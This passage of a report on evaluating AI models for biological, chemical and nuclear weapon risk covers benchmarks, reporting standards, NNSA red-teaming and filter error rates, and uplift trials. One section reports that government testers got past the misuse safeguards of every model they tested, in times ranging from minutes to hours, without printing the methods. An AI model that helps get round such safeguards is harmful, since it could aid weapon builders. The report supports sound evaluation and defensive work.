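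Ellison and colleagues found that many questions are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. An average over the whole test can hide such gains. For example, if models already answer the 80 easier questions on a 100-question test correctly, going from 5 to 15 correct answers on the 20 harder ones triples the score on that part but raises the overall score only from 85% to 95%.

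The expert baseline may also be unreliable. In AISI's 2024 tests, two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each question on chemistry and automation, and 11 each answered a different portion of the advanced biology questions. Suppose that three experts score 38%, 48% and 58%. Their average is 48%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the average of experts like them runs from about 23% to 73%. A model that scored 60% would beat all three but might still be no better than the average expert. The experts' qualifications also matter. AISI's later baselines include people with professional experience it considers equivalent to a PhD, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy, and someone with that background may know little about fixing a failed experiment.

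### Whether a low score can rule out danger

Defenders of written tests can accept that a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous and still argue that a low score is informative. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help to someone building a weapon, so evaluators can use cheap written tests to decide which models need expensive trials.

Failing the test is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous if dangerous models very rarely fail. Suppose that one model in five would give dangerous help, and that 95% of those models pass, as do 60% of harmless ones. A model that fails then has a 3% chance of being dangerous, down from 20%. Passing raises the chance only to 28%. But if the testers don't draw out the models' full abilities, so that 70% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones pass, a model that fails still has a 13% chance of being dangerous.

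Refusals can have the same effect, and so can a poor choice of questions. WMDP leaves out information that its creators considered too sensitive to publish, and a model might do badly on general chemistry but be good at the one step where most attackers fail. A low score is reassuring only if the test covers something an attacker needs and the model performed as well as it could, with its safeguards off. The score also applies only to the model with the tools that the testers gave it, so they may need to repeat the test when better tools appear.

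The larger problem is that frontier models now rarely get low scores. In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). Written tests can still show that smaller models lack the knowledge to be dangerous. For the most capable models, a high score mainly shows that evaluators can't assume the model is harmless for lack of knowledge, and they need other evidence to judge how much it would help someone build a weapon.

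### Models that design proteins and genomes

Written tests are little use for most biological design models because, unlike chat models, they don't answer questions in prose. They learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and they produce outputs such as predicted structures or designs for new molecules.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes, 16 of which became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. The article adds that a fairly small model can do such work if it is trained on the right biological data. AISI could therefore miss such a model, because it chooses which models to test partly by the computing power used to train them.

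The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its plans for testing biological models in a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The person hired will turn general worries about what a model might enable into measurable questions, then compare the model's output with published experimental results and expert opinion. Where appropriate, outside laboratories will run experiments to learn whether good results on a computer carry over to the laboratory, since a protein that looks right on screen may not work in a cell. The advertisement also mentions research into safeguards such as access controls.

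Chat models may also make specialised tools easier to obtain. Some developers withhold part of a tool's method or data to protect its commercial value or prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to build ReproBAIT, which tests whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. The institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if agents can do this, withholding the details may offer much less protection. An evaluator who tested the chat model and the design tool separately could miss this danger.

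Britain is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the government is contributing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab may therefore get most of its support from companies whose models it has reason to examine.

### The STREAM reporting standard

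Readers can judge a score only if they know how the testers obtained it, and developers often leave this out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model report that claims performance "above human average" without saying which humans. Some developers publish results only for a version of the model with its safeguards on. Others alter a published test. OpenAI, for example, made a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the new scores with older ones unless the company documents the change well.

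STREAM is a checklist for these reports, which McCaslin and colleagues drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It covers six areas:

- **Relevance to a threat.** The report should name the danger that the test relates to, state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the worrying ability, and include a sample question and answer.
- **Construction and marking.** It should give the number and type of questions, how the testers checked their quality, and how far markers agreed.
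- **Elicitation.** Readers should learn the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get the best from it.
- **Results.** Scores should come with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline.** The report should describe the human participants and any differences between their test and the model's, or explain why it has no human baseline.
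- **Interpretation.** Developers should give their overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long they had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

The most valuable requirement seems to be that developers state in advance what would rule a danger in or out, because this makes a bad result harder to explain away. The question about time is also useful, since developers often test on tight commercial schedules. If a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give it to an independent body such as AISI and include that body's statement in the report.

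STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. Government testers don't meet all of its criteria either. AISI replaced model names with colours in its 2024 results and deliberately avoids comparing named models in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Readers can follow the overall trend but can't tell from either publication how a particular company's model performed.

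## Expert probing, from classified nuclear tests to safeguards

Frontier models now rarely do badly on written tests, so evaluators also ask specialists to question the models. They call this red-teaming, after military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, assessments of some risks already depend on expert red-teaming and on trials with people, and others may have to rely more on expert judgement.

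### How experts question a model

If a model recommends too high a temperature for an experiment, a written test would only record a wrong answer. A chemist can tell the model that the experiment failed and ask why. If the model then corrects the temperature, the error may not matter much, but if it repeats the same advice, a novice might never get any further. The chemist can also judge whether the help is useful, since a correct answer may be in every textbook, while a partly wrong one may include the one detail that people struggle to find.

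Expert probing is closer to how people use a chatbot than a fixed list of questions is, and experts can change course when they notice something unexpected. But it is hard to repeat, and its results are hard to compare. Two experts will ask different questions, and if the second model they test seems more dangerous than the first, they may have got better at asking. Evaluators can reduce the problem by having the same people question both models without knowing which is which, and by asking other experts to score the transcripts.

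Expert probing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is when a novice uses it, because an expert knows what to ask and spots bad answers at once, while a novice may not. But experts can miss rare behavior. If a model gives seriously dangerous help in 2% of conversations and the experts hold 50 conversations, there is a 36% chance that they never see it. They would need about 150 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%.

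### Nuclear questions and secret answers

US law makes it difficult for AI companies to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons, because checking an answer normally requires knowing the right one. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design and make these weapons is secret unless the government has declassified it, so an AI company can't lawfully write or keep the answer key. Even a physicist with a security clearance can't tell colleagues who lack one whether a model's answer is right. Anthropic says it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) because this information is sensitive.

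NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. There, they could presumably ask questions too sensitive for a public chatbot. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025.

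### Turning the tests into a filter

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a filter for Claude. The NNSA drew on what its staff had learned to list signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list in a form it could lawfully share with the company, much as a pharmacy can teach its staff which purchases to report without teaching them how to make a bomb.

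Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated both concerning and harmless prompts, starting from examples supplied by the NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the intended labels. They then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

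When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, the headline figure was 96% accuracy, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported. This figure combines two kinds of error that have very different consequences:

- A **false positive** is a harmless conversation that the filter flags as concerning, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic reported none in this test.
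- A **false negative** is a concerning conversation that the filter misses. The filter detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts, so it missed 5.2%.

Overall, 96.2% of the labels were right. Since all the errors were misses, these percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. For every 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the results would be as follows:

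| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 693 | 38 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 269 |

In a set of just over 300 prompts, only about 80 would therefore be harmless. A filter that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate of nearly 4%, using the usual 95% confidence level. That rate matters because concerning conversations are very rare in practice. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are concerning. The filter would catch about 95 of them, but if it also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise almost 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

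The filter did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to identify these as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations were more complex than the clear-cut test examples, but judges that the filter still worked well. It hasn't published error rates for real traffic, and the number of missed conversations there would be especially hard to establish.

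### The arrangement in 2026

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). President Trump's announcement gave them six months to phase it out. The company had refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

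MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in August over the wider restrictions on federal use, but that an appeals court in September upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The California ruling is probably more relevant to the NNSA, which isn't part of the Pentagon, but it doesn't require the NNSA to resume anything it stopped.

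Neither side appears to have announced whether the nuclear testing continued. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear tests. This is weak evidence that the work ended, because the company may only have changed how it organises its reports. Anthropic could also keep running the existing filter without the NNSA, although it would probably need the agency's help to update the list of warning signs.

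Some secret testing with the company continued despite the dispute. In June 2026 an unnamed US official described an exercise in which Anthropic and American intelligence agencies used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems. The model found some within hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The official cautioned that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time.

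Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but the offer doesn't show that any of them built a similar filter. The evidence that other companies accept classified testing in general is firmer. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre, then called CAISI. NIST said the agreements support work in classified environments and that experts from across government may take part. Its announcement doesn't mention the NNSA, though the Energy Department belongs to the taskforce that brings these experts together.

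### Objections to the nuclear work

Outsiders know that the NNSA questioned at least two Claude models, but they don't know what it found. Anthropic's account of the partnership gives error rates for the filter but no results from the year of red-teaming before it. The company's February 2026 report has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks, compared with about twelve on biology.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because if the NNSA published which answers were right, readers would know which of a model's claims to trust. But the NNSA could probably reveal, without helping a weapons programme, how many specialists took part, how long they spent and what they counted as serious help. Outsiders could then at least judge how thorough the search was.

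Independent checks are also scarce. The filter's published error rates come from the company that built it, although the NNSA confirmed the labels and doesn't profit from sales of Claude. Anthropic reports one partly blind check, in which some of its own red-teamers entered deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the filter was running, and the filter flagged them. This shows that the filter worked on real traffic, but not that it would catch somebody posing as a student. A better check would use new prompts, including less obvious cases, written by scientists with security clearances who had no part in designing the filter.

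A more basic objection is that most people couldn't build a nuclear weapon, with or without a chatbot, because they couldn't get the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large industrial facilities. Suppose a terrorist group has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the material, and then a 50% chance of turning it into a working weapon. If a model raised that 50% to 90%, the group's overall chance would go from 0.05% to 0.09%. The Amazon study described earlier based its nuclear scenario on obtaining and moving material, the step where such a group would most likely fail.

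Defenders of the work can answer that even four extra chances in 10,000 are worth preventing when a success could kill a huge number of people. They can add that the NNSA also has to worry about states. A government that already has the material would get the full benefit of the same help, raising its chance of success from 50% to 90%. However, a state has its own physicists and can run an open-weight model that no company monitors, so a filter on Claude would probably do little to stop it. The objection is convincing against the idea that a chatbot could hand terrorists a bomb, but it is a weaker argument against the filter, whose drawbacks seem small compared with the harm it might prevent, provided it doesn't block much legitimate work.

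### Why governments test safeguards too

Most users get a model with its safeguards on, so a very capable model with strong safeguards may add less risk than a weaker model with none.

Suppose that, without safeguards, model A can give useful help with 90% of dangerous requests and model B with 40%. Model B has no safeguards, while model A has safeguards that an attacker gets past on 5% of attempts. On a single attempt, model A gives useful help 4.5% of the time, so it is much safer than model B. But if the attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance of getting past the safeguards at least once rises to 64%, and the chance of useful help rises to 58%, above model B's 40%. If the developer closes the account after three attempts, the chance of useful help falls to 13%. Testers therefore need to know how many attempts an attacker can make, as well as how often a single attempt works.

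Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards and gives vetted users direct access to Mythos, which has looser ones. A test of capability alone, run without safeguards, would give both the same score and so miss the difference in safeguards.

To test safeguards, specialists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's rules forbid. In December 2025, AISI reported that its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is real progress, though the comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. But seven hours isn't much for a determined group with the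 right skills, and whoever succeeds can share the method with people who couldn't have found it.

AISI had by then found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Basic, widely available methods worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to get past. Safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology, and models answered some harmful requests without any attack. AISI found that the differences between models depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into its defences, which suggests that weak safeguards often result from developers' spending and priorities rather than technical limits.

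Weak safeguards can also have political consequences. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration that hackers could exploit gaps in the safeguards of Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to find security flaws. The Commerce Department then issued an export control order, and Anthropic shut both models down, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Fights to Bring Most Powerful AI Models Back Online*. More than 100 security experts and industry leaders objected that the models weren't uniquely good at finding flaws and that defenders needed them. The government lifted the restrictions after a weeks-long dispute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. To judge the marginal risk, officials needed to know whether the gaps were real and how the models compared with the alternatives.

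Filters that catch more dangerous requests usually block more harmless ones too. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's filters because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor. The filters still block some harmless security work, although they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Testers need to include harmless requests as well, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counted only successful attacks.

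## Trials that compare people with and without AI help

An expert can judge whether a model's advice is correct, but has to guess whether a novice could follow it. To find out, researchers set novices the same task, let only some of them use a model, and compare the results.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat model, usually novices, because specialists are scarce. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The AI group can use language models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. If participants chose their own group, the most able might all choose AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether better results came from the model or from the participants' ability. Random assignment spreads ability and determination roughly evenly between the groups, provided they are large enough.

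Both groups attempt a proxy task, a harmless substitute for dangerous work. One example is keeping ordinary cells alive in a dish, which requires the sterile technique that riskier work also needs.

The people who mark the results shouldn't know who had AI, because knowing could sway a close decision. The participants will know, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and those with AI may try harder or feel more confident as a result.

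### Trials of planning and written work

In an early trial, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the trial found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). This means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. But a trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from summer 2023, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

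In a later study by the AI Security Institute, non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol in virology than non-experts with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Transformer's wording refers to likelihood, but people often use the same words for odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of people succeed without AI, 50% would succeed with it at five times the likelihood, but only 36% at five times the odds.

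The same ambiguity affects the headline result of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026). (This is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) The study, from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large increase.

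On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so these results may overstate the novices' performance relative to the experts.

The evidence is also limited because only ten of the 57 participants did the written and multiple-choice tests, which make up six of the eight. These ten had no scientific background, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues assigned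 them at random, and each typically did one of the longer tasks.

Novices with AI did no better on one long virology problem, scoring 53% compared with 58% for those without. Both groups had the published paper containing the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants to interpret information rather than find it, which would mean that much of AI's help elsewhere came from finding the right source. Refusals by the models and a section accidentally left out of the instructions may also have affected the scores.

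Amazon's trial, described earlier, was much larger, but it split its 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, with three groups for each. For each kind of weapon, one group of about 45 planned an attack without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Another group did not use AI, and a third used it from the start. The organisers balanced the groups by experience with language models.

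In chemistry, Gupta and colleagues found no technical improvement, but revising with AI improved the operational side of the plans almost enough to meet their threshold. No group revised its plans without AI, so this comparison can't separate the model's help from any benefit of having a second day. The comparison between plans written from scratch doesn't have this problem.

Developers' own trials have often been tiny, and Zhang and colleagues mention earlier ones with 8 to 10 participants. They can still affect how a company releases a model. A trial by Anthropic found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

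### Trials in the laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US Energy Department's weapons laboratories, ran and funded a small pilot, and OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a task that takes about three days. Five of them, chosen at random, had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

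On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished, and chemical analysis found the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without. Groups of five are too small to establish much, since even a result of five against two wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably hid some of the difference between the groups.

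The pilot was more useful for showing how AI help can go wrong. In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based o1 didn't seem to have this problem, but some participants found that reading its long answers slowed their work.

AISI has run laboratory studies too. Transformer quotes its finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. To measure uplift, evaluators also need to know how many novices would succeed at the same tasks without AI.

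*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the most informative laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using only harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

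The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The 77 people in the AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The organisers blocked language models, including the AI summaries in search engines, for the 76 people in the control group.

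An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the groups. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed them so the assessors couldn't tell which came from the AI group. The researchers registered their hypothesis before the trial began and their detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. These precautions are especially important because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design.

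Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is consistent with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

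In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.025), but the researchers did not correct for making several such comparisons.

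After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. For completing all three central tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These estimates use much more of the data than the main comparison. They deserve less trust than an analysis planned in advance, though, because researchers who have already seen the data can choose, even unintentionally, a method that finds an effect.

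The table summarises the main trials. "Control" refers to people without AI.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| AISI, reported by Transformer | Non-experts | 2025 or earlier | Write a virology protocol | Feasible protocol almost five times more likely with AI |
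| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory staff | ChatGPT o1 | Make bacteria produce a protein | Finished: 4 of 5 with AI, 3 of 5 control |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Virus-related laboratory work | Main outcome: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% control. Later estimate per task: 1.42 times (0.74–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Biology problems on a computer | Accuracy: over 17% with AI, about 5% control. Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
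| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Unnamed, unreleased | Plan attacks with four kinds of weapon | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

### Why the results seem to disagree

The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls the studies by Hong and Zhang and their colleagues the most rigorous attempts yet to test AI biosecurity risk empirically. The two studies appeared in the same month, but one found a large effect and the other found little. Both used much the same models, so the models' age can't explain the difference, though it may help explain why RAND found a smaller effect in 2023 than later planning studies did.

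A likelier reason is that computer problems test knowledge and reasoning, while laboratory work also requires manual and visual skills that come with practice. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping. The control group, which did not have the models, became more convinced that AI would have helped.

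The difference between written and physical work only partly explains where AI helped. AI helped most with growing cells, which takes manual skill, probably because the models could give step-by-step instructions. Participants struggled to get useful help with assembling DNA, which required working out on a computer which pieces and materials they needed. The models often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as the control group. AISI's plasmid tests, described earlier, showed a similar weakness.

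Participants' skill with AI also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices with AI. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model scored 49% by itself. The novices may have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of poorly growing cells might have been the easiest way to ask for advice. But heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users, so more use alone might not have helped.

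The studies also measured success differently. A participant who answers dozens of questions provides dozens of data points, but in the laboratory trial each person's eight weeks of work produced a single yes or no on the main outcome, and nearly all were no. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and someone who starts well is counted several times.

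### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. If p₁ and p₂ are these two rates and p̄ is their average, a standard formula gives the number of people needed:

**people per group = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

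The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. With p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and p̄ = 0.075, the top of the fraction is (0.730 + 0.312)², or about 1.086. Dividing by 0.05² (0.0025) gives about 435 people per group, or 870 in all. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, the trial would take about 136,000 hours of participants' time.

The trial of 153 people, with about 76 per group, had only about a 21% chance of detecting this doubling. For a trial of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, success would have to rise from 5% to about 20%. Hong and colleagues calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their figure is higher partly because they tested only whether AI raised success, not whether it lowered it.

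The trial was less able to detect an effect of AI than the researchers had planned. Their pilot work suggested success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that the small effect surprised many experts. With or without AI, assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than the researchers had expected, although growing cells was easier.

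The trial therefore can't distinguish between AI that makes no difference and AI that nearly doubles a novice's chance of completing the central tasks. Even if that chance is small, nearly doubling it would matter to someone worried about mass-casualty weapons, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the AI is safe. The gain of 15 percentage points that forecasters expected is unlikely, because a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better.

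Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by choosing a task of moderate difficulty. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% takes only about 93 people per group. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, which leaves room for AI to make a difference. This works well if AI makes success fairly common, but researchers learn very little if the AI group nearly always fails too.

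Their other suggestion, which seems more useful, is to divide the work into separate segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Someone who fails the first segment would then still provide evidence about the others. However, the trial would no longer directly measure whether anyone can complete the whole process.

### Harmless tasks, ageing models and paid volunteers

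Success at a harmless task may not predict success at a dangerous one. The laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants didn't have to get materials or set up a laboratory, either of which could defeat a real attacker. The trial also simplified the DNA work and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one continuous process. But participants could use their models only during sessions and weren't allowed to study at home, which made the trial harder for them than for a real attacker who could work all day for a year. These differences affect both groups, so they don't necessarily bias the measured effect of AI, but they mean that 5.2% is not an estimate of the chance that a novice with AI could make a dangerous virus.

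Trials are also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. All the laboratory trials in the table used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Active Site presents its result as a snapshot of mid-2025 to compare with later trials, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. A finding that an old model gave little help is weak evidence about a new one, but a finding that it helped a lot is more likely to still apply, since new models are unlikely to be less helpful unless developers strengthen their safeguards.

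To reduce the delay, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that researchers run a few large trials, identify where AI helped or failed, and turn those moments into automated tests for every new model. For example, the imaginary red button could become a test in which a model has to explain how to operate a machine from a photograph. Governments could run such tests within days. They would still need to repeat the human trials occasionally, because a new model may help in ways that nobody saw with the old one.

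Volunteers may also lack an attacker's determination. This seems a minor problem in the trial of 153 people, who received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the work, and 128 of whom attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. It may be a bigger problem in the computer-based study, where most people taking the written tests were staff on hourly pay with no reward for good answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to trust that they didn't cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist. Low motivation could bias the result in either direction. A bored person without AI may give up early, which exaggerates the benefit of a model that answers at once, while a bored person with AI may accept its first answer without checking.

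Finally, if a trial leaves a model's safeguards on and finds no effect, the model may have refused to help. The trial of 153 participants mostly avoided this problem by turning off the safety filters, although the models may still have had some training to refuse. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards, but 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That percentage is hard to interpret because some participants may have struggled without mentioning it, and many questions may never have triggered a refusal.

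Whether a trial leaves the model's safeguards on should depend on what a government wants to know. Leaving them on gives an estimate of the help an ordinary customer could get today. Turning them off gives a closer estimate of the help available from an open-weight model, or from a closed model whose safeguards an attacker has defeated.

### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers remedies for several of these problems. Its 33 guidelines draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Some are standard good practice, such as registering the plan in advance, calculating the sample size, hiding group membership from markers and sharing the data. Others deal with problems specific to AI:

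- Researchers should measure people's skill with AI and knowledge of the subject before drawing lots, then balance the groups on both.
- They should record how much each person actually uses AI, because members of a control group can easily open a chatbot on their own phones.
- They should log effort, since access to AI may make people work harder or give up sooner.
- They should keep the model version fixed during the trial.
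- They should declare any support from companies whose models they are testing.

The researchers who ran the laboratory trial already followed much of this advice. They registered their plans, tracked the use of AI and asked the control group about cheating (four of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally). They didn't fix the model versions, so OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. A fixed version makes the result easier to interpret, but a real attacker would switch to a better model as soon as it came out. Recording when each model became available and who used it may be a reasonable compromise.

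The most demanding guideline sets a significance threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. The threshold is strict because early studies in a new field set precedents, and false positives are common when researchers have many ways to analyse their data. Under this rule, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 740 people per group instead of about 435. The better result for growing cells, at p = 0.025, would count only as suggestive.

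Romero-Severson and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They argue that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, and that uplift studies should focus on describing how AI changes what people do. Their pilot partly supports them, since its observations were more useful than its success rates. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs an estimate of how much the model helps, and detailed observation of ten people can't provide one.

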